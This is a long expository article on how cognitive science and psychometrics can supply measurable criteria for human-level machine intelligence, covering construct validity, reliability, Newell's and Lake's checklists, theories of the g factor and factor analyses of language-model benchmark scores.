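# Measurable criteria for human-level machine intelligence from cognitive science

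## What it takes to measure general intelligence

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to match people across the whole range of mental work, from remembering and reasoning to learning new skills and understanding other people. Researchers usually call a machine with this ability an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI differently, which is one reason some of them said in 2026 that it already existed while others disagreed. Cognitive science, the study of how minds take in, store and use information, is relevant to this dispute because psychologists have spent more than a century turning everyday words for mental abilities into scored tests, and have learned a good deal about how such tests go wrong.

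### From an ability to a score

Psychologists call an attribute that can't be observed directly, and has to be inferred from behaviour, a construct. Memory is an example, since an observer judges how good a person's memory is by seeing them recall a telephone number or forget an appointment. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

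To measure a construct, a researcher has to operationalise it, which means stating which observations count as evidence and how they become a number. For memory a common choice is digit span. An examiner reads out a string of digits, about one a second, and the person repeats it. The strings grow longer until the person fails, and the score is the length of the longest string the person gets right. Suppose the examiner adds that anyone who reaches seven has a good memory. Memory is then the construct and the digit procedure its operationalisation. The length of the string is the criterion, meaning the quantity that decides the verdict, and seven is the threshold. (In older writing on tests, "criterion" often has another sense: an outside outcome, such as success in a job, that a test should predict.)

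The examiner might have made each of these choices differently, for example by asking for the digits backwards or for the plot of a story a week later. Thresholds are also a choice, and examining bodies have procedures for setting them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, the Angoff method. Judges picture a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates, so three questions with averages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give a pass mark of 1.8. The result depends on how the judges picture the borderline candidate, and setting a threshold for human-level intelligence requires a similar picture.

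### Reliability

A test must give consistent scores to measure anything. Classical test theory writes an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the person's true score and E is error from lapses of attention, lucky guesses or a noisy room. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences, or the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Longer tests are more reliable because errors partly cancel. If a test has reliability ρ, making it k times as long with equivalent questions raises its reliability to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Doubling a test's length, for example, raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75.

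Testing machines brings its own sources of error. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people on ten mental faculties, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn that a generative system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps, so a single run is weak evidence of what the system can do. Grading by people or other models adds more error. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

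A test can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A digit-span test played through a crackling loudspeaker might rank people the same way every week, but by their hearing rather than their memory. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible.

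### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imagined test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a teacher tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

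More studies can separate the two readings. In the example, test scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. This is convergent evidence, because different measures of the same construct agree. The scores have almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which should have some connection to academic ambition. This is discriminant evidence, and it makes the rival reading hard to defend.

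Real tests have failed to show discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike published in 1936 on the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. Each correlated more strongly with its counterpart in an ordinary test of mental alertness, which measures general ability, at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. The data therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. A new benchmark for "machine curiosity" or "machine metacognition" could fail in the same way.

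Validity comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then about 36 per cent is relevant. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent.

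These calculations rest on Cronbach and Meehl's view that scientists make clear what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They call this web of laws the construct's nomological network. The network can start from very little. People first judged heat by touch. Mercury columns roughly agreed with touch, but observers agreed better about the mercury, melting points came out steadier, and the kinetic theory of gases later explained why the mercury rose. People could then trust the thermometer when it disagreed with touch. Similarly, Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments, and psychologists later trusted the score over the teachers. Impressions of how clever a machine seems might serve as the same kind of starting point, provided that researchers eventually find a better measure and trust it over those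 impressions.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carry out the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. An AI researcher who borrows a human test may therefore be using one that nobody has properly validated on humans.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) shifted the focus of validity from tests to the interpretation of their scores. On this account, the same score can support a conclusion about one group but not about another. Whether a human test keeps its meaning for machines depends on measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both populations.

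Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of the construct, as digit span leaves out memory for faces, skills and the events of last week. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when difficult prose in a history test penalises poor readers, or raise them, as when some people taking a comprehension test already know the passage. Digit span has both problems as a test of a language model's memory. The model receives the digits as text that stays in its input, so it can copy out a string far longer than any ordinary person could repeat. Its score would exceed any threshold set for people but give almost no evidence of whether the system remembers what it learned a month ago.

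Irrelevant easiness can let a system pass a test without any of the ability the test is meant to measure. Caban reports a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline tasks. Training on material that resembles a test is a subtler problem, which psychologists have long known as coaching. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's point that a higher score after coaching is genuine if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test questions because a system that has already seen the answers can score well without the ability.

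### Breadth, performance and inner workings

Arguments about general intelligence often confuse how many kinds of task a system can handle with how well it does them and whether it does them as people do. These don't always go together. A chess engine plays better than any human, but it does nothing else, and it searches positions in a way no human could. An ordinary adult can handle thousands of kinds of task but is mediocre at most of them. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework, which Burnell and colleagues build on, therefore treats capability and generality as separate dimensions.

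The question of inner workings needs a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who analysed information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level the procedure it follows, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* give his example of a cash register. It computes addition, with its usual laws, by adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine, and its parts are wires and transistors. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compares a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed roughly performs it, and a silicon chip built to do the same. The three are alike at the most general level and differ below it. Marr thought that the choice of algorithm depends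 partly on the hardware, but that the task alone determines the computational theory.

Burnell and colleagues work at the top level, judging what a system accomplishes and staying neutral about how. A test that required human-like mechanisms would fail a capable machine for being built differently. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel similarly considered passing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in a text conversation, sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence. They noted that humans would fail the reverse test of passing for a machine, because they cannot imitate even a pocket calculator without long delays.

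It is hard to stay neutral about mechanism, though. Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions, but add that automatic pattern matching would not typically count, which concerns how a system reaches its answers. The exclusion makes sense because the procedure behind a score affects what the score predicts. A system that matches patterns may fail on unfamiliar problems that one applying the rule could solve. Psychologists study process for the same reason. Cronbach and Meehl cite a researcher who studied how people solved a navy aptitude test and found that it involved two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Even if the criterion for AGI doesn't require a system to work as humans do, interpreting its scores can still require knowing something about how it works.

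### The origin of the term AGI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing would set off an unstable arms race. He used the term for systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can learn and apply general knowledge, and could do the work of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They had to be able to replace people in jobs such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was.

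The term entered AI research separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-author of the DeepMind proposal, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". None of them knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, a statistical summary of how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, but he had doubts about "general" because no real system will be good at everything.

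In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) loosely describe AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems unknown to it at its creation. This standard is more demanding than Gubrud's, since a machine that ran a mine perfectly without understanding its own abilities might satisfy his but would not satisfy theirs. However, Goertzel and Pennachin do not say how to measure the qualities they name, and they give no number for "a reasonable degree". The field has tended to accept this imprecision. In the introduction to a later volume, for example, Wang and Goertzel treat the precise definition of AGI as part of the field's subject matter.

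### What "human-level" leaves open

Goertzel and Pennachin preferred "general" to "human-level" because they thought the human level very hard to define for machines built unlike people. Human competence varies too much from task to task. They note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. A machine could therefore match people on one version of the problem and beat them easily on the other, so the claim that it is "human-level at probability" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the version.

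A test of human-level performance also needs to specify which people the system is compared with. Typical adults can repeat about seven digits, young children fewer, and trained memorisers dozens. A system that repeats twelve is therefore above the level of typical adults but far below that of trained memorisers. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which is one defensible choice among several.

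Test conditions can change what a test measures. Digit span becomes a test of writing if people can use pencil and paper. Peh and colleagues trace how examiners dealt with books, calculators and computers, and find that each tool changed the construct from what people can do unaided to what they can do with the tool. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, for instance, sorts its mathematics questions by whether a calculator matters to them. The problem is more acute for AI systems because developers surround a model with a harness, the software that feeds it tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, since that is what people will use, but they acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. They require, at a minimum, that the human participants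 get the same tools.

The last choice is how to score the system. Burnell and colleagues place each system on the distribution of human results and distinguish one that beats the median person on every faculty from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all of them. Either could be called "human-level". They also consider requiring the best score in the sample, but find it difficult to estimate the uncertainty of a maximum. Once all four choices are made, even a modest claim can be tested, such as the claim that a system with no notes or outside tools repeats strings of digits at least as long as the median adult in a stated sample can repeat after one hearing.

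## Checklists of what a human-like mind must do

A machine could repeat digits perfectly yet fail to hold a conversation or learn a game, so anyone testing general intelligence has to decide which abilities to include. Cognitive scientists first approached that decision by writing lists of abilities.

### Newell's criteria

Allen Newell, a founder of both AI and cognitive science, thought psychologists were so absorbed in particular experiments that they had lost sight of the whole mind. He complained, for example, that they had proposed various limits on short-term memory to explain their laboratory results without showing that a person with those limits could still function intelligently. In 1980, and again in 1990, he listed thirteen things that a theory of the human mind must account for, with less than two pages of explanation each time.

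In 2003 the psychologists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere reduced the list to twelve criteria, added a question for grading theories on each one, and called the result the Newell Test. They applied it to classical connectionism and to their own theory, ACT-R. Classical connectionism, from which today's deep learning descends, explains thought using networks of simple, neuron-like units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. ACT-R combines if-then rules with a store of facts that become easier to retrieve the more often and more recently a person has used them.

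| Criterion | Question for the grader | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute anything a computer can, with human-like slips? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
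| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it produce everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Could it take a test of language proficiency? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what phenomena such as metacognition are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it produce the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
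| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities change? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and to other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts map onto the brain? | Best | Worse |

The grades rank each theory's results only against its own other results. Every theory gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Anderson and Lebiere had planned to give ACT-R ordinary letter grades, but reviewers persuaded them to include a rival theory, and they did not think it right to grade their own theory in competition with it. Researchers can use the ranking to see where a theory needs work, but not to decide which theory is better. Nor can a theory pass, because each one gets a "best" and a "worst" however good or bad it is overall.

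ACT-R did best on real time because each of its processing steps has a stated duration, so a model built in it can't press a button within a tenth of a second of seeing a light. Connectionist networks did badly on vast knowledge because new learning tended to overwrite old. Language was among their stronger areas, but Anderson and Lebiere still judged them "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college entrance exam. Language models, which are far larger neural networks, now do well on such exams, so the exams no longer separate machines from people.

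Anderson and Lebiere were grading theories of the human mind, so part of their test does not apply to machines. They count it as a success that ACT-R can't remember a long list of digits read out at one a second, because people can't either. A machine should not be penalized for remembering more. The last three criteria don't apply either, because they concern how human abilities arise and what carries them out, rather than what those abilities achieve. The other nine could serve as criteria for a machine.

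### Objections to the Newell Test

The psychologist Richard Young objected to the first criterion. Newell had equated flexibility with computational universality, the capacity to compute anything that any computer can. A system either has this capacity or lacks it, whereas people find some tasks easy and others hard. Young proposed that a theory should make tasks as easy or hard as people find them, and Anderson and Lebiere called his version superior. Niels Taatgen, who had worked on ACT-R, wanted the other criteria to rule things out too. For example, a theory of learning should be unable to learn what people cannot.

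Other critics disputed the contents of the list. Petros Gelepithis pointed out that it omitted emotion, creativity and social life, although Newell's 1990 version had included living in a social community. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that emotion and social behaviour were well-justified criteria, but said they had wanted to keep the number of criteria manageable for one article. They said the big missing criterion was accurate prediction of experimental results, which they might give half of the total weight.

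The philosopher Joseph Agassi doubted that anyone knew enough about language or learning to judge whether a theory explained them. This is a serious problem for judging theories of the mind but less so for judging machines, because an observer can tell whether a machine converses well without knowing how people do it.

### Fitting experiments and explaining intelligence

James McClelland and three fellow connectionists questioned the strategy of aiming for breadth. They preferred to study a few tasks closely and learn from small mismatches between a model and human data. McClelland had helped build a model of how the surrounding word helps people recognise a letter. It fitted the data fairly well, but a critic showed that it got the exact form of the effect wrong. The error came from leaving random variation out of mental processing, and later models included it. A researcher content with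 rough fits across many tasks might never have found the error.

Cassimatis (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, argues that fitting models closely to human data can also lead researchers away from intelligence. He compares cognitive scientists to people who study birds and could predict how fast a bird flaps from its weight and speed without learning how it stays in the air. By their standards the Wright brothers' aeroplane would be a poor model because its wings did not flap, yet it showed that certain principles were enough for flight. Likewise, he argues, researchers should account for the fact that people are intelligent, by writing a program that behaves intelligently, before they try to match reaction times and error rates.

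Cassimatis names three problems that such a program would have to solve and that a good model of a single task can avoid:

- **Qualification:** People recognise exceptions that nobody taught them. A hill on a map means a hill on the ground, unless developers have since levelled it or the map shows shifting sand dunes. But if satellites constantly update the map, the symbol is reliable even for dunes.
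- **Relevance:** People find the few facts they need among everything they know, often in less than a second.
- **Integration:** People combine logic, probability and memory in solving one problem, although the best models of each used very different methods.

He also imagines a program that discusses someone's schedule as well as a human assistant, and asks whether anyone would dismiss it because its reaction times were not human. Chatbots now hold conversations of this kind, and scientists still disagree about how far they explain human thought. That is consistent with his argument, because he asks first for a program as intelligent as a person, and then for evidence that it works as people do.

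### Ingredients of human-like learning

By the mid-2010s, neural networks were matching people on some tasks, and cognitive scientists asked what the networks still lacked. In 2017 Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman listed ingredients they thought a machine would need in order to learn and think like a person. They contrasted recognising patterns with building models of the world, which people use to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan.

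Two of the ingredients appear in infancy. Intuitive physics is a basic grasp of how objects behave. By about two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. For example, an observer who sees one character stop another from reaching a box sees this as hindering, or as helping if the box holds something harmful that the second character doesn't know about.

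The other main ingredients concern learning. People build causal models, which represent what produces the events they see. They form new ideas from familiar parts, which is called compositionality, much as they can form a new letter from familiar pen strokes. They also learn to learn, using experience of earlier tasks to master a new one from few examples. Lake and his co-authors left open which ingredients are innate.

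They illustrated the gap with handwritten characters. A standard set of training images contained 6,000 examples of each digit from 0 to 9, and the best networks misclassified only 0.2 per cent of test images, close to human accuracy. But people can recognise a new character after seeing it once, and can also draw it, divide it into strokes and invent others in the same style. Accuracy on digits therefore did not measure how many examples a learner needed or what else it could do with what it had learned. Lake, Tenenbaum and another colleague had already narrowed this gap in 2015 with a program that represented characters as sequences of strokes and learned new ones from a single example.

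Their other illustration was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, and reached human level on 29 of them. On Frostbite, it trained for about 924 hours of game time and scored less than 10 per cent of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 83 and 172 per cent of the professional's score, but the stronger one had reached only 8 per cent after 100 hours. Two of the paper's four authors watched expert play for two minutes and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice. The trial was informal and both players had a stake in the result, but the difference is large.

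A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game, while the DQN started with none. Lake and his co-authors agreed, and replied that using such experience is exactly what machines need to learn. The objection still matters for measurement, because a count of practice hours means little without knowing what each learner already knew.

Later systems closed much of the Atari gap. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference score on all 57 games in a standard set, but with far more practice than any person would need. In 2021 EfficientZero scored above the human reference on average across 26 games after about two hours of play on each, although an average can hide poor results on some games. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and planned with it, which supports the emphasis on model building, but it had no built-in version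 of an infant's understanding of physics or psychology. A machine apparently doesn't need all the ingredients to gain some of the efficiency they were meant to explain.

Lake and his co-authors also asked how a player would cope with a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. The DQN would have needed retraining. Language models accept a new goal written in a sentence, so this limitation did not apply to neural networks in general.

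### The learner's own goals

The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer replied that the list left out autonomous learning. Engineers had to give each deep-learning system an objective for every new task, whereas children choose what to explore, guided by curiosity and contact with other people. Oudeyer pointed to robots that choose the activities on which their predictions or control are improving fastest. These robots learned to walk in any direction on slippery surfaces and to handle soft objects. In simulations, the same principle produced stages of vocal development like those of infants.

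Lake and his co-authors had mentioned children's "desire to uncover the underlying causes" of events but had not listed it as an ingredient. Replying to commentators in *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2017) acknowledged that several had found the list incomplete and had proposed many additions. They also addressed disagreements over whether the ingredients are innate, whether people hold coherent theories or fragments, and whether thought uses symbols. Oudeyer's point matters for testing because Frostbite supplies the score, so even a perfect result would not show whether a system can find something worth learning for itself.

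### Scoring a checklist

A checklist shows what a model leaves out. ACT-R accurately predicted reaction times in many experiments, but the Newell Test showed how little it explained about language. A checklist also guards against mistaking narrow success, such as a chess engine's, for human-level intelligence.

Turning a list into a score is much harder. In 1992 the AI researcher Steven Vere proposed a "Cognitive Decathlon", in which well-rounded systems would compete on their total score across many events. Athletic decathlons use official tables to convert jumps and running times into points, but no such table exists for Newell's criteria. Suppose one machine meets seven of the nine criteria that apply to machines, missing only learning and language use, while another meets six, including those two. The first would score higher on a simple count, though most people would consider it less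 intelligent.

The lists also don't specify how much of an ability is enough. Facebook researchers trained a network called PhysNet on between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes to judge whether a small tower of blocks would fall. It did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better on computer-generated ones. But it could answer only that question, while a person can also predict what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or shook the table. Nobody had set a threshold for deciding whether PhysNet's ability counts as intuitive physics.

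To credit partial success, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposes in *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project* replacing broad abilities with hundreds or thousands of short scenarios for a child-like robot, roughly ordered by difficulty. In an early scenario, the robot climbs a ladder to fetch a box. In later ones, it moves a badly placed ladder and explains why, refuses to climb a ladder with loose rungs, and suggests how to make that ladder safe. The order is only partial, because a robot that climbs fluently but explains nothing is neither ahead of nor behind one that explains well but climbs clumsily. Sloman accepts that researchers could turn such results into a single number, but warns that any such number will mislead.

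Good scoring cannot show that a checklist is complete. Newell's two versions differed, and Newell's critics and Lake's critics each found something missing. Items can also overlap, as Anderson and Lebiere admitted of learning and development, and a total score then counts the same ability twice. The ten faculties in DeepMind's later proposal may also overlap. Psychologists have tried to determine how many separate abilities people have by giving many tests to the same individuals and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

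## General intelligence as a pattern of correlations

The English psychologist Charles Spearman was one of the first to try this. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he compared pupils' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics at a preparatory school with their musical talent and with how small a difference in pitch they could hear. All 15 correlations between the six measures were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Pitch correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music. The sample was small, and the pitch results come from only 22 pupils, but psychologists have since found the same pattern of positive correlations in many cultures and with many kinds of test.

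People who do better than others on one test tend to do better on the rest, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In the study of intelligence, "general" refers to this pattern of differences between people, whereas most AI researchers use the word to mean how many things a person or machine can do.

Spearman also noticed a regularity in the sizes of the correlations. Classics correlated 0.78 with English and 0.63 with music, a ratio of 1.24. The same ratio was 1.18 for French, 1.25 for mathematics and 1.35 for pitch. A single common factor would explain why these ratios are so similar. If each measure depends partly on the factor and partly on something of its own, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings (their correlations with the factor). The loading of classics is then part of both 0.78 and 0.63 and cancels out of the ratio, leaving the loading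 of English divided by that of music, which is the same for every subject. Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities share a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and deliberately left open what it was.

### Extracting a common factor

To summarise the correlations among k tests, a researcher first rescales each test's scores to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is k. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across test-takers, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and dividing that by k gives the share of the total variance that the component explains.

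If all k tests correlate with one another at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r. For three tests that correlate at 0.6, it is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the first component explains 2.2 of 3 units of variance, or 73 per cent. The other two components explain 0.4 units each. Spearman's six measures correlate at 0.61 on average, and their first component explains about 68 per cent.

These percentages also depend on the number of tests and the method of analysis. For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component explains a share of r + (1 − r)/k, which is higher when there are fewer tests. With three uncorrelated tests, it still explains 33 per cent. At a correlation of 0.6, it explains 73 per cent with three tests but 63 per cent with twelve. A principal component includes some of the variation specific to each test, whereas factor analysis separates this from what the tests have in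 common. For the three tests at 0.6, factor analysis gives each a loading of about 0.77, the square root of 0.6, and the common factor explains 60 per cent.

Psychologists call the general factor from a varied set of tests the g factor, or g. In people, it usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in test scores.

### Four explanations of g

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, distinguish psychometric g, which is a summary of correlations, from psychological g, a real quantity in the mind or brain that causes them. Psychometric g is well established. Psychological g is in dispute, because several quite different accounts of the mind lead to the same correlations.

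The simplest account is that one quantity affects performance on every test. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and the American psychologist Arthur Jensen later favoured the speed or efficiency with which the brain processes information. If two tests each have a loading of 0.77 on this quantity, they correlate at 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.6. Researchers have linked intelligence to processing speed, working memory and brain size, among other things, but have not agreed that any of them is the single cause.

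The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that no such quantity was necessary. He imagined a mind made of many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, with each test drawing on a random sample of them. If there are N bonds and two tests use proportions p₁ and p₂ of them, the tests share p₁p₂N bonds on average. If each score is the sum of its bonds, the correlation is p₁p₂N divided by √(p₁N × p₂N), or √(p₁p₂). Two tests that each use 60 per cent of the bonds therefore correlate at 0.6. The formula is again a product of one number for each test, so it also produces the steady ratios that Spearman noticed.

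Jensen and another psychologist, Hans Eysenck, raised objections to this theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should need few bonds. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks should need many of the same bonds. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, while the loss of widely used bonds should harm many. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, adds that a bond which can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed much of what he claimed to explain away. All these objections rely on more than the correlations. The first two, for example, also assume that narrow tests use few bonds and that similar tests use many of the same ones. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable,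 though they describe how the brain works in radically different ways.

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more selective kind of overlap, in what they call process overlap theory. Many kinds of test require people to control their attention and keep a goal in mind. Each test also needs processes of its own, for handling words, say, or shapes. In a simplified version, two tests might each depend equally on five independent processes, three of them the same attention processes and two specific to the test. The tests would correlate at 3/5, or 0.6. (The full theory is less simple, because weak attention can hold back performance however good the specific processes are.)

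Van der Maas and his co-authors proposed a fourth explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake, where water quality, plants and animals affect one another. A survey of many lakes might find that the good ones were better on every measure, even though no underlying "lake energy" caused the pattern.

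In the model of van der Maas and colleagues, an ability stops growing when it reaches xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ, where Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help and Mᵢⱼ is how much each unit of ability j adds to it. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, drew all the K values independently and set every M to 0.05. Solving the equations shows that each ability's final level is proportional to its own K plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 K values. Because all of a person's abilities share that sum, any two abilities should correlate at about 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The results looked almost the same when they removed the links between abilities and instead drew K values that were correlated, as they would be if they had a common cause.

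The sum in the mutualism model combines several abilities and isn't itself an ability. One person may have a high total because of an excellent memory, and another because of a gift for language. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom conclude that if this model is right, g is an index with no causal role and there is no point in looking for it in genes or the brain.

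Evidence from development might help distinguish the accounts. A classic study found almost no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and their performance at 18. Mutualism predicts this, because the abilities have had little time to affect each other in early childhood. A theory based on one lifelong quantity needs a further explanation for the result, such as the difficulty of testing infants. But analyses of AI systems usually start from the equivalent of a table of adult scores, which contains no developmental evidence.

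### Language models as test-takers

Researchers can apply the same analysis to language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took the scores of 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They then chose 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and factual knowledge.

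All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor was strong partly because the tests were very reliable, since many had hundreds or thousands of questions and models don't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also narrower than a good human battery. All of them used text, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Even so, the correlations were higher than those between the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which average 0.55 to 0.60.

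The narrower abilities were much harder to identify. Ilić and Gignac had grouped the tests under four broad abilities from CHC theory, a standard classification of human abilities, but a model with those four under a general factor gave impossible negative variances. After exploring the data, they settled on the general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The original groups failed because they did not match the correlations between tests. HellaSwag, a common-sense test they had classed as reasoning, correlated 0.95 with a test classed as reading, but only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests. Thorndike's test of social intelligence had failed in the same way.

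Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability". They left open whether it represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that models acquire by training on similar material. Their tests couldn't distinguish the two, because few of them contained problems clearly new to the models.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor changes as models develop. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance in these models' scores. He then left out the science benchmark and analysed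 four periods separately.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. In Krakauer's interpretation, companies at first all built larger models and trained them on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Later the companies began to specialise, and the general factor weakened.

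The evidence for the last drop is weak because it comes from only four models. Four models can differ in only three independent ways, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the abilities are unrelated. Adding or removing one model could also change the figure a lot. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. The two middle periods provide slightly better evidence. Between them, the first component's share of the variance on all five benchmarks fell from 92 to 77 per cent, but each figure is based on seven models.

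The drop may also come from the tests. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between leading models once they score above about 90 per cent. Random error then accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities still improve together.

He also reports that models trade one skill off against another beneath the general factor. When he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. However, removing a component on which five tests have almost equal weights forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero, so the average correlation must be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

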